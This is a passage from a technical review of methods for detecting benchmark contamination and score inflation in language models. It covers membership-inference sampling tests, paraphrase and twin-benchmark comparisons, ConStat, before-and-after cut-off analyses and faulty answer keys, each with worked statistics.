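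The table shows how often CDD and perplexity correctly classified GSM8K items as exposed or unexposed on the largest model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Sela chose the threshold that gave CDD the best results on each set of items, so the low figures are not due to a badly chosen threshold.

| Trainable parameters | Method | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million (LoRA) | CDD | 50% | 50% | 51% |
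| 0.8 million (LoRA) | Perplexity | 58% | 63% | 78% |
| 25 million (LoRA) | CDD | 50% | 59% | 92% |
| 25 million (LoRA) | Perplexity | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 405 million (full) | CDD | 50% | 51% | 96% |
| 405 million (full) | Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the model had gone through a single copy three times, CDD's accuracy was between 50% and 53% on all three benchmarks, whatever the fine-tuning method. Perplexity and Min-K% beat CDD in every condition where any of the three methods did better than chance, but a text-only auditor cannot use them.

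One GSM8K problem shows what CDD misses. Martha has 18 crayons, loses half and buys 20 more, so she ends up with 29. After LoRA training with the smaller number of parameters on ten copies of the problem, the model answered 42 at temperature zero and 38 in a sample. It had learned the format of GSM8K solutions but not this solution. After full fine-tuning, it reproduced the official solution both times. CDD can detect only the second kind of training, for which the exposed items had an average peakedness of 0.34.

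These results are hard to apply to commercial models, which are far larger and may memorize more easily. Dong and colleagues found that one exposure raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of exact matches more than twentyfold, from 0.35%. Sela suggests that the number of trainable parameters explains the difference, since even a small LoRA setting trains about 4 million of them in a model of that size. Both studies fine-tuned models directly on the test items and did not test items that appeared once, early in pretraining, which should be harder to detect.

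A low CDD score is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, and a high one means little without controls. The test is most useful for items that need long, free-form answers. It takes 51 requests per item, and the provider has to allow temperature zero.

### Comparing continuations with the real text

Other sampling tests give the model the beginning of a text and measure how closely its continuations resemble the real one. Unlike a completion test, they give credit for partial matches. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaneko, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces SaMIA, which gives the model the first half of a text and samples ten continuations. It calculates the share of words in the real second half that appear in each continuation, then averages the ten results.

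On four open models, SaMIA's AUC was between 0.60 and 0.66. It did better on long texts (0.71 to 0.80 for 256 words) than on short ones (0.53 to 0.56 for 32 words), which is a problem for benchmarks with short questions. The texts came from WikiMIA, which even a word-count classifier can sort by date, so these figures may overstate how well the method works.

SaMIA counts every shared word, including common ones such as "the". Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, count only words that belong to a matching run of at least L words:

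coverage = words of the real ending inside matching runs / all words of the real ending

If the real ending has 100 words, L is 5, and a continuation reproduces one run of 12 words and another of 8, the coverage is 0.20. Matching runs shorter than 5 words don't count. Hallinan and colleagues sampled 50 to 100 continuations of each text. One way to combine the scores is to keep the highest, since a model should rarely come close to reproducing an unseen text even once.

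With book passages, the AUC reached 0.91 for one version of GPT-3.5. For GPT-4o, it was 0.83 when the test compared Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after March 2024. Hallinan and colleagues built a harder test from 2016 and 2024 versions of the same articles, and the AUC fell to 0.55. Much of the earlier success probably came from differences in subject and date. The harder test may understate what coverage can detect, because GPT-4o could have trained on an intermediate version of an article that resembled both the 2016 and 2024 versions.

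Another weakness of long continuations is that once the model chooses a different word from the original, the rest may diverge too. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) avoids this with SimMIA, a method that samples one word at a time. SimMIA gives the model the real text up to each word, samples the next word repeatedly and scores how close the samples are in meaning to the real word. It then repeats the process with several unseen texts in front of the passage. If the model has memorized the passage, these texts should raise the scores less, or lower them more.

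Yi and Li tested three commercial models by instructing them to return only the next token. The process starts at the second word and runs twice, so a 32-word passage with 10 samples per word takes 31 × 10 × 2 = 620 samples. The AUC was 0.867 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 for GPT-5 Chat and 0.754 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. SaMIA's AUC was between 0.570 and 0.657 on the same models.

The exposed passages described events from 2015 and 2016, while the unseen ones dated from 2025. The texts that Yi and Li prepended also came from the 2025 group, so they could have helped the model with other 2025 passages simply by showing it the period and the kind of events to expect. An experiment on an open model supports this suspicion. When Yi and Li took the extra texts from a different set of unseen Wikipedia passages, the AUC fell from 0.70–0.75 to about 0.5. They conclude that the extra texts should come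 from the same domain as the passage, but both sets came from Wikipedia, so the period may matter more.

*Leak It* (2026) points out that SaMIA's average is only one way to summarize a set of samples. An auditor can also look at the most extreme scores or at how much the samples agree. The paper also reports that a model may reproduce a few texts even when the overall test does no better than a classifier that never queries the model. An auditor should therefore read the highest-scoring continuations individually, since one long, unpredictable match can be stronger evidence than the average.

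### Context that helps or disturbs

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) puts another item from the same benchmark in front of the one being tested and measures whether the model then predicts the tested item's text better or worse. The extra item usually helps a model that hasn't seen the benchmark, because it shows the format, style and vocabulary. A model trained on the benchmark has already learned these, and the extra item can disrupt its recall of the exact wording.

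CoDeC computes the average log-probability of each item's tokens with and without an extra item in the prompt. A benchmark's score is the share of its items for which the average falls when the extra item is added. On 13 open models, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999. It requires token probabilities, so a text-only auditor cannot use it directly.

A high CoDeC score does not prove that the model trained on the benchmark itself. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. Training on synthetic questions in the same style could have a similar effect. The score also depends on the dataset, and a varied collection of unseen texts can score close to 50%.

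### Testing one token at a time

Lau and colleagues adapted this idea to text-only access. Instead of measuring how the probability of the real next token changes, they check whether the model's single most likely token changes from right to wrong or the reverse:

1. Draw 100 documents from the dataset. For a benchmark, these are items.
2. For each one, find the three other documents with the most similar wording and take 100 tokens from each. These excerpts are the context.
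3. Choose up to 16 positions in the document.
4. At each position, give the model the real text up to that point and request the next token at temperature 0. Do this once without the context and once with the context in front.
5. If the prediction was wrong without the context and right with it, count it as helped. If it was right without the context and wrong with it, count it as hurt. Ignore predictions that were right or wrong both times.

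The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse:

score = hurt / (helped + hurt)

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two patents and a small Pythia model. For the older patent, which the model had trained on, the context helped 2 predictions and hurt 11, so the score is 11/13 ≈ 0.85. For the other patent, which dates from 2025, the context helped 10 predictions and hurt 1, so the score is 1/11 ≈ 0.09.

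Every query starts from the real text, so a wrong guess at one position cannot affect the next. The model must continue the text instead of replying to it, so the method relies on prefill.

Only about 10% of predictions change when the model sees the context, so an auditor who picks positions at random wastes most of the queries. Lau and colleagues instead pick positions where the preceding words in the document also appear in the context. If the document reads "a method of manufacturing an electronic" and the context includes "manufacturing an electronic device", the context strongly suggests "device" as the next word. Their rule skips the first ten tokens, requires a match of at least two tokens just before the position, and takes the longest matches first. It reached the same accuracy as random selection with about a third of the queries.

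The maximum number of requests is

100 documents × 16 positions × 2 conditions = 3,200

Testing every position in 100 documents of 300 tokens each would take about 60,000.

Choosing positions this way also lowers the scores, because it favours places where the context is likely to help. In Lau and colleagues' experiment with randomly assigned collections of text, the context hurt 20% of the changed predictions on seen text and 7% on unseen text. At random positions, the figures were 36% and 21%. A score well below 0.5 can therefore still be a sign of exposure, and an auditor should not expect scores as high as the older patent's 0.85. Scores are comparable only if the auditor uses the same rule to choose positions in the benchmark and the controls.

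### Results on open models

Lau and colleagues compared how well their method and three other text-only tests separated datasets a model had trained on from datasets it had not. They used 11 open models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | AUC for whole datasets |
|---|---|
| Context test | 0.952 |
| Completion after a 50-token opening | 0.732 |
| SimMIA | 0.674 |
| SaMIA | 0.562 |

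They also set a threshold for each model using only the unseen datasets of the other models, as an auditor might have to. The context test then detected 116 of 129 exposed datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unexposed ones. At a similar false positive rate, no other text-only test detected more than 51 exposed datasets.

The exposed and unexposed datasets differed in date and subject, and a classifier that never queried the models separated them with an AUC of 0.718. But it found none of the exposed datasets at a false positive rate of 5%, so these differences are unlikely to explain the whole result.

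The context test's lead over SaMIA almost disappeared in the experiment with random groups, where its AUC was 0.858 and SaMIA's was 0.835. Lau and colleagues got a higher AUC than either, between 0.90 and 0.94 depending on the choice of positions, with an even simpler measure that ignored the context and counted how often the model predicted the right token. In the main comparison, this measure's AUC was only 0.67 to 0.79.

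The models in the random experiment had just been fine-tuned on the exposed texts, which made those texts unusually easy to predict. In the main comparison, each dataset was a small part of a much larger body of pretraining data. Plain accuracy may therefore be the better measure for benchmark items that a developer added late in training, while the context test may be better for earlier exposure. An auditor can calculate both from the same queries, because half of them omit the context.

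Further training does not seem to erase the signal. After supervised fine-tuning or training on human preferences, the AUC stayed the same or rose for four of the five models tested, and fell from 0.910 to 0.859 for the fifth.

Most of the exposed datasets in the main comparison were large sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and medical papers. A benchmark, by contrast, may have only a few hundred items, and the model may have seen much more text of the same kind elsewhere. Lau and colleagues say their score measures how closely a dataset resembles the training data. Like CoDeC's, the score could be high for a benchmark the model has never seen if the training data included many similar questions.

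### The audit of five commercial models

Lau and colleagues then audited Kimi-k2.6, two DeepSeek models and two Claude models. They regard the results as exploratory. The table shows some of the scores for the three models that continued the text properly.

| Dataset | Kimi-k2.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
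| GPQA Diamond | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| AIME 2026 (control) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Reddit posts from 2026 (control) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The Wikipedia scores best indicate whether the audit worked, because all three models have almost certainly trained on Wikipedia. Kimi scored only slightly higher on Wikipedia than on the Reddit posts. DeepSeek-V3 scored lower on Wikipedia than on either control. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher on Wikipedia than on both controls, but the 95% intervals overlapped. If the test cannot clearly detect Wikipedia, the low MMLU scores are not evidence that the models never saw MMLU.

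Kimi-k2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have no published training cut-offs, so their training data may include some of the controls. Kimi's provider also required a temperature of 0.6, although the trials on open models suggest that this alone would not hide a strong signal.

The Claude audits failed because the models usually replied to the text instead of continuing it. Without the context, Claude Opus 4.5 produced the right next token at only 0.5% of positions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.2%, compared with about 73% for open models with prefill. If Claude comments on a text shown alone but continues it when the context comes first, the prediction changes from wrong to right and the test counts it as helped, while the reverse change counts as hurt.

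Both errors occurred. Opus 4.5's score of 0.95 on a collection of medical papers is weaker evidence of exposure than it looks, because in all 19 cases where a prediction got worse, the model had reformatted the text or replied as an assistant after seeing the context. Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.11 on Wikipedia, mainly because it failed to continue the articles when it saw them without the context.

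For the other models, Lau and colleagues blame the models' high ability. The context can correct a prediction only if the model was wrong without it. A strong model already predicts most of the words in common or highly structured text, so the context changes few of its predictions. The score then depends on those few positions. Suppose an audit covers 1,600 positions and half of the changed predictions get worse. If 10% of the predictions change, there are 160 changes and the 95% interval for the score is about 0.42 to 0.58. If only 1% change, there are 16 changes and the interval is about 0.26 to 0.74, even if the changes are independent.

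This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Among the open models, the AUC for single documents fell slightly from the smallest to the largest Pythia model, from 0.811 to 0.796, and more clearly in the RWKV-4 family, from 0.785 to 0.724. All of these models are far weaker than the commercial ones. Hallinan and colleagues also found lower AUCs for newer models on their harder Wikipedia test, at 0.64 for one version of GPT-3.5 and 0.55 for GPT-4o. They suggest that privacy protections have improved, but the two groups would also be harder to separate if the newer models predicted unseen text well.

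As a model becomes more capable, CDD is likely to produce more false positives, because the model becomes more certain of its answers and repeats them more often. The context test is instead more likely to give an inconclusive result.

Lau and colleagues suggest testing rarer or more complex text, which strong models still predict poorly. In a benchmark, this could be the unpredictable details that suit a completion test, such as invented names. But their rule for choosing positions favours words that the context suggests, and such details seldom appear in other items. An auditor would need a different rule, tested first on an open model with known training data.

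An auditor can run two inexpensive checks before interpreting a benchmark's score. First, the model should predict the right token at a large share of positions without the context, which shows that it is continuing the text. Second, texts that the model has almost certainly trained on, such as old Wikipedia articles, should score clearly higher than new texts of the same kind. If either check fails, the auditor should report the test as inconclusive, whatever the benchmark's score.

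## Comparing scores with reworded, new and later items

The tests so far check for exposure. To find out whether a benchmark score is too high, an auditor must compare it with the model's score on other items that should be equally hard. The comparison needs only answers that the auditor can mark right or wrong, so it works on any API, without prefill, and the model can reason at length as it did for the published score.

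A gap between the two scores suggests that the benchmark score is inflated but doesn't show why. The model may have trained on the test items or on very similar ones, or its developer may have released whichever of many candidate versions scored best on the benchmark. The lack of a gap doesn't rule out exposure, because the model may have forgotten the items or been able to solve them anyway.

### Rewording each item

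The cheapest comparison pairs each item with a paraphrase. The model answers both versions, and the auditor sorts the items into four groups. With 1,000 items, the counts might be

| | Right in the paraphrase | Wrong in the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the original | 700 | 90 |
| Wrong in the original | 50 | 160 |

The model scores 79% on the originals and 75% on the paraphrases. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this four-point drop. It ignores the 860 items that had the same result both times. If the wording made no difference on average, the other 140 should split about evenly, with 70 in each group. With b = 90 items right only in the original and c = 50 right only in the paraphrase, the test statistic is

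χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 140 ≈ 11.4

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 7 times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.0007). The 95% interval for the drop is about 1.7 to 6.3 points.

Pairing the items makes the test more sensitive. If the auditor treated 79% and 75% as scores on two unrelated sets of 1,000 items, p would be about 0.03. The advantage disappears if the model's answers are erratic. With 290 items answered correctly only in the original wording and 250 only in the paraphrase, the drop would still be four points, but p would be about 0.09. Erratic answers are one reason to use a temperature of zero where the provider allows it.

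*Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) applies McNemar's test to 32 models. Its method, C-BOD (Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector), uses a language model to reword each question and leaves the answer options unchanged. 27 of the 32 models did significantly worse on about 14,000 MMLU questions reworded by Claude 3.5 Haiku than on the originals. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 90.56% to 88.35%. The paper reports this drop of 2.21 percentage points as 2.44%, which is relative to the original score.

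C-BOD labels a model as overfit whenever the drop is statistically significant. With this many questions, even a tiny drop can be significant. If 2,000 answers change, a net loss of 88 correct answers is enough for significance, although it lowers the score by only about 0.6 points. An auditor should therefore report the size of the drop as well as its p-value. Angulo and colleagues advise reporting both scores with intervals and choosing the transformations before scoring.

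A variant for multiple-choice benchmarks replaces the right option with "none of the others", which then becomes the right answer. A model that remembers the old answer now has to rule out the remaining options. The auditor should also shuffle the options, because a model that remembers only the letter could otherwise still be right. This variant doesn't suit questions that ask for the best answer, since removing the best option makes the second-best one correct. It also makes other questions harder, because ruling out three options can take more knowledge than recognizing one.

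### Brittleness and faulty paraphrases

Rewording can lower a model's score even if the model has never seen the benchmark, because some models are brittle and small changes in wording disrupt their answers to any question. To control for this, the auditor rewords unseen control items in the same way and subtracts the drop on those items from the drop on the benchmark. The same control works for the "none of the others" variant.

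Suppose the score in the example drops four points on the benchmark and one point on 1,000 control items, an excess drop of three points. If about as many answers change on the controls as on the benchmark, the 95% interval for the excess runs from −0.3 to 6.3 points. The four-point drop was highly significant, but the part that brittleness doesn't explain could be due to chance.

C-BOD has no such control. Cohen-Inger and colleagues report similar trends on GPQA, which they chose partly because they considered it less likely to be contaminated. If it is less contaminated, the similar drops suggest brittleness or poor paraphrases more than contamination. But GPQA is also a public benchmark, so these results can't establish which explanation is right.

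They also found that the scores of larger and more accurate open models tended to drop more when items were reworded, and suggested that these models depend more on the benchmark's phrasing. However, a model that mostly guesses has few correct answers to lose. A faulty paraphrase also lowers a model's score more, on average, if the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Either effect could produce the same trend without contamination.

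Faulty paraphrases are a serious problem when the drop is only about two points. If 1% of the paraphrases no longer match their official answers, a model that scores 90% can lose about 0.9 points. OpenAI's o3 checked all the C-BOD paraphrases and found problems in 1–2%, which the researchers corrected. People also reviewed about a fifth of the MMLU paraphrases. Even so, one of the paper's examples is faulty, because the original problem divides 7 by the *reciprocal* of an integer and the paraphrase divides 7 by the integer itself. The paper attributes the model's wrong answer to its reliance on familiar phrasing, but as printed, neither version has a whole-number solution.

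An auditor can ask people to solve a sample of the paraphrases without seeing the official answers. The auditor can also read every item whose result changed (140 in the example) and remove the faulty ones. Reading only the 90 that the model got right in the original wording would be quicker but would bias the result towards finding no drop.

Which model writes the paraphrases also matters. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions and tested six models on both versions. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on average, but GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by 8.9 points. With so few questions, that rise could be chance. A model's own wording could also be easier for it, which would hide inflation. Here too, a model from a different family should do the rewording.

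### How much exposure raises a score

Rewording cannot reveal inflation that carries over to the new wording. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) shows how large the missed inflation can be by deliberately exposing models to answers and measuring the effect on their scores.

Singh created 2,048 groups of tasks in Python and SQL. Each task shows a key and four possible values, only one of which makes the program work correctly. A private list links the keys to the correct values, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess. For each language, Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on the list entries for half the tasks and the other on the entries for the other half. Every task therefore had one score from a copy that had seen its entry and one from a copy that had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison.

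| Model | Language | Unexposed accuracy | Gain, original tasks | Gain, reworded tasks | Gain, restructured tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.83% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.01% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points on the original tasks and by almost the same amount on reworded ones. An auditor comparing Gemma's scores on original and reworded SQL tasks would find about 0.35 points of inflation, when the true figure was 10.66. Restructured tasks, which keep the same solution but use a different database layout or programming interface, would reveal about half of the inflation in this case and none in two of the others.

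These gains cannot predict how many points exposure would add on a real benchmark. The fine-tuned copies were trained on each entry 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats, and the gains depended on settings that Singh chose for each model and language. Unexposed models could only guess, which left room for a gain of 75 points. On a real benchmark, a capable model may already solve most items, leaving less room for inflation. But a model may remember a natural question and its worked solution more easily than an arbitrary key.

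### ConStat: using other models to correct for difficulty

An auditor can look for inflation that survives rewording by testing the model on new items. The difficulty is that new items may be harder or easier than the benchmark's. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for this by measuring how other models perform on both sets:

1. Choose a reference set of items to compare with the benchmark.
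2. Score a varied group of reference models on both sets, and include an imaginary model that answers at random.
3. Sort the scores on each set from lowest to highest. Pair the lowest score on the reference set with the lowest on the benchmark, the second-lowest with the second-lowest, and so on.
4. Fit a smooth curve through these pairs. The curve converts any score on the reference set into a predicted score on the benchmark.
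5. Score the audited model on both sets and calculate

inflation = actual benchmark score − predicted benchmark score

In one of their examples, the audited model scores 60% on the reference set and 72% on the benchmark. The benchmark is much harder, so reference models that score 60% on the reference set would be expected to score 37% on it. The estimated inflation is therefore 72 − 37 = 35 points. Comparing 72% with 60% directly would have suggested only 12 points. If the reference set had been harder than the benchmark, a direct comparison could have made a clean model look contaminated.

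Dekoninck and colleagues use bootstrapping, as in the overlap rule for guided instruction, to judge whether chance could explain the result. They resample both the items and the reference models and recalculate the inflation each time. The p-value for inflation above zero is the share of these estimates that exceed twice their average. If the average is 6 points and 1% of the estimates exceed 12, p is 0.01. When the estimates are symmetric around their average, this share equals the share that fall below zero. In the 35-point example, p is 0.0001.

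ConStat distinguishes three kinds of contamination, depending on the reference set:

| Kind | Reference set | What inflation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | Paraphrases of the benchmark items | The score depends on the exact wording |
| Sample-specific | New items of the same type | The score depends on the particular items |
| Benchmark-specific | Another benchmark for the same skill | The score depends on the benchmark's style or format |

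To evaluate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 on half of the items in a benchmark, under many training settings. They analysed 61 resulting models, 46 trained on the original wording and the rest on paraphrases. ConStat detected 89% of the syntax-specific cases and 98% of the sample-specific ones. The best rival methods detected 85% and 71%, even though the researchers had tuned those methods' thresholds on items known to be clean. ConStat's estimates of sample-specific inflation closely matched the true score gap between the trained and untrained halves. The one model it missed on new items had a gap of only about five points.

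All 61 models had trained on the benchmark in some form, so these detection rates give little idea of how often ConStat would flag a clean model. The trial also shows the limits of paraphrases. Among models that ConStat flagged with paraphrases of GSM8K, its estimate of the inflation was on average 2.28 times as large with new items as with paraphrases. Most of the models it missed with paraphrases had trained on reworded items or had made only one pass through the data.

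The researchers then tested each of their 20 reference models against the others. They found no syntax-specific contamination, but five results suggested sample-specific inflation of about 3 to 8 points. Mistral 7B, for instance, scored 39% on GSM8K, about 8 points more than its score on new items predicted.

Benchmark-specific results are harder to interpret. Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its score on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the difference in format caused the gap. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, but their MathQA test required a single token naming the chosen option. A small model trained to reason step by step would do much worse on the single-token format whether or not it had seen GSM8K.

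ConStat partly answers the objections to paraphrase tests. If brittleness or wrong official answers also lower the reference models' scores, the curve accounts for the drop. But the correction assumes that the new items affect the audited model's score much as they affect the reference models' scores, and the Phi-2 result shows that this assumption can fail.

The method also depends on clean reference models. If their scores are inflated, the predicted score will be too high and ConStat will underestimate inflation in the audited model. Dekoninck and colleagues removed Mistral 7B from the reference group for this reason, but kept two other suspicious models. Choosing reference models is especially hard when auditing one of the strongest models. If it scores higher on the reference set than all the reference models, the prediction requires extending the curve beyond the data.

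GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the paraphrases and the new items of the same type, so results for GPT-4 Turbo itself would be unreliable.

### Writing a twin of the benchmark

People can also write the new items, which avoids the biases of a language model. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a benchmark of 1,205 new problems designed to match GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and aimed for a set number of solution steps. Another person then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because larger numbers can make the same problem harder for models.

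They checked in three ways whether the two sets were equally hard:

- **Telling them apart.** People saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and picked the odd one out 21.83% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
- **Solving them under time pressure.** In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.
- **Testing old models.** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which trained on data from before GSM8K's release, had similar scores on both sets.

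The first check is good evidence that the problems look alike, but the other two are weaker. With only 14 people, the timed test could miss a modest difference in difficulty, and the old models were too weak to solve many problems in either set.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. With this many problems, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 3 points for a single model that scores around 80%. But almost every version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models scored lower on GSM1k, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

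The strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues consider that the developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data, or that the models may have become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, whose score fell by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

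GSM1k also shows why a gap is weak evidence of exposure to the test items themselves. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on synthetic solutions may have taught it how to solve GSM8K problems without exposing it to the problems themselves.

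These results cover models available up to July 2024, and a newer model's score on GSM1k would be harder to interpret. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K by then, which leaves little room for a gap between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues also committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025, so later models may have trained on it. They had to send the problems to commercial APIs, and kept a small reserve in case those problems leaked. An auditor of a current model would need a new set of problems matched to a harder benchmark, with some of them held back from every API.

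A twin has to match the benchmark's format as well as its subject. Liang, Yu and colleagues, in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, compare scores on public benchmarks with scores on private tests that they build from recent scientific papers every six months. The private tests ask models to put sentences in order, fill gaps or choose the next passage. For a single pair of tests, their measure of overestimation is

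2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

A model that scores 80% on a public benchmark and 40% on sentence ordering gets 2 × 40/120 ≈ 0.67, even if it has never seen the benchmark and is just worse at sentence ordering. The paper also gives a version based on each model's rank among the others, which corrects for a test that is harder for every model. But a model that is unusually bad at sentence ordering would still look contaminated.

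### Comparing items from before and after the cut-off

Some sources, such as programming contests, publish new problems regularly, so an auditor can compare a model's scores on older problems with its scores on those published after its training cut-off. In an early informal test by Horace He, GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 of the easiest pre-2021 problems on the contest site Codeforces, but none of 10 recent ones. This looks like memorization, though a site's problems can also become harder over time.

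Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, looked for a pattern that greater problem difficulty alone would not explain. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. If GPT-4 had learned solutions from the web, it should do better on problems that appeared more often, but only among those published before its September 2021 cut-off. They used regression to separate this effect from the effect of difficulty, as measured by each problem's official rating.

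The Codeforces data included 6,738 problems from before the cut-off and 1,378 from after it. Among the older problems, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of GitHub mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's code would pass a test case. There was no such association among the newer problems. The association among the older problems is small, since 4.5% higher odds would raise a 50% pass rate to about 51%. But a general rise in difficulty would not explain why it disappeared among the newer ones.

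The other results are less clear. For GPT-3.5, the association was 2.5% before the cut-off and 1.4% after it, and the 95% intervals overlap. On Project Euler, a site for mathematical programming puzzles, neither model solved any of the roughly 70 newer problems. With no successes, the regression cannot show whether GitHub mentions still mattered. Roberts and colleagues also acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could affect both a problem's presence online and a model's ability to solve it.

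Comparing score changes across programming languages can provide another clue. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before its cut-off but only 32.8% of later ones. For Scala, the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, its success rate stayed low and stable. The paper treats the falls as possible contamination. If the newer tasks were simply harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages, although a proportional fall from an already low score would be only a few points and easy to miss.

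*InteractBench* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for a sudden fall in scores on competitive programming problems. Their scores changed only gradually. However, each point on the curve is the average for all problems from a given year onwards, which can hide a sudden fall. If a model scored 60% on problems from each of the first four years and 40% on those from the fifth, the curve would show 56%, 55%, 53%, 50% and 40%, so the fall would seem to begin years before it did. Separate averages for each period would show the fall more clearly.

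### Why a change after the cut-off depends on the questions

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) challenges this approach. The researchers had a language model write 1,643 reasoning questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period, then tested eight models with different cut-offs. Scores rose by an average of 2.19 percentage points after the cut-offs, rather than falling. The researchers think this may be because newer papers led to easier questions.

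They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the papers' abstracts, and scores usually did fall after the cut-off. In a set based on papers from an earlier study, three models' scores fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. In their own set, three other models' scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.3 points when a language model graded the answers, and one of these falls became a slight rise under another scoring method.

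The two kinds of question may give different results because they test different things. A model can fill a gap in an abstract by remembering its wording, but solving a problem based on a theorem in the paper takes several steps of reasoning, and having read the paper may not help much. The flat scores could therefore mean that the models had seen the papers but gained nothing from them on these questions. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a model may be contaminated even if its score does not fall.

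A further experiment used LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower after their cut-offs. When o4-mini rewrote 400 of the problems without changing their solutions, the clear fall disappeared. This doesn't prove that the original fall was a false alarm. An auditor needs four scores to interpret such a result, as in these invented examples:

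| | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 60% | 45% |
| Rewritten problems, case A | 45% | 45% |
| Rewritten problems, case B | 60% | 60% |

When a model scores lower on newer problems than on older ones, rewording both sets can close the gap in two ways. If rewording lowers the score only on the older problems, this suggests that the model relied on their familiar wording, which would support contamination. If it raises the score only on the newer problems, perhaps by making them clearer, the original gap may have come from how the problems were written.

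If scores still fall on later problems after the problems are rewritten, the auditor can test a second model with a later training cut-off on the same problems. If the later problems are harder, both models' scores should fall at the same date, whereas contamination should make each model's score fall after its own cut-off. Problems published between the two cut-offs are the most informative, because only the second model can have trained on them.

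## Answers that only exposure explains: faulty answer keys and planted markers

A score comparison can show that a benchmark score is inflated but not why, whereas some individual answers are direct evidence of the cause. Suppose a benchmark's official answer to 17 × 6 is 112. The correct answer, 102, would be marked wrong. A model that answers 112 has either made the same mistake as the benchmark's creators or learned their answer. One match could easily be a coincidence, but matches on many wrong answers are hard to explain without exposure. Each match also earns a point that the correct answer would not, so it is evidence of inflation too.

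The same reasoning applies to answers that are arbitrary instead of wrong, such as a random string in the benchmark's files.

### Wrong keys in existing benchmarks

Popular benchmarks contain many errors. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, and they found errors in 57 of the 100 virology questions. The checked questions form a dataset called MMLU-Redux.

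Gema and colleagues then used the original answer key to compare several models' accuracy on faulty and sound questions in the seven subjects with the most errors. Models usually scored lower on the faulty questions, as expected if they were working out the answers. In professional law and formal logic, some scored about as well or better on the faulty questions, which Gema and colleagues say may be evidence of memorization.

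That evidence is weak because "faulty" covers five kinds of error, including unclear questions and questions with several correct options. A capable model can still reach the official answer in many of these cases. For example, the professional law questions often omit the jurisdiction, and a model that assumes US law can reason its way to the official answer. In one formal logic question, two options are equivalent formulas that differ only in their brackets, but MMLU counts just one as correct. A model that understands the question has an even chance of choosing it. A handful of answers could also reverse the comparison, because most of the 100 questions in each of these subjects were sound.

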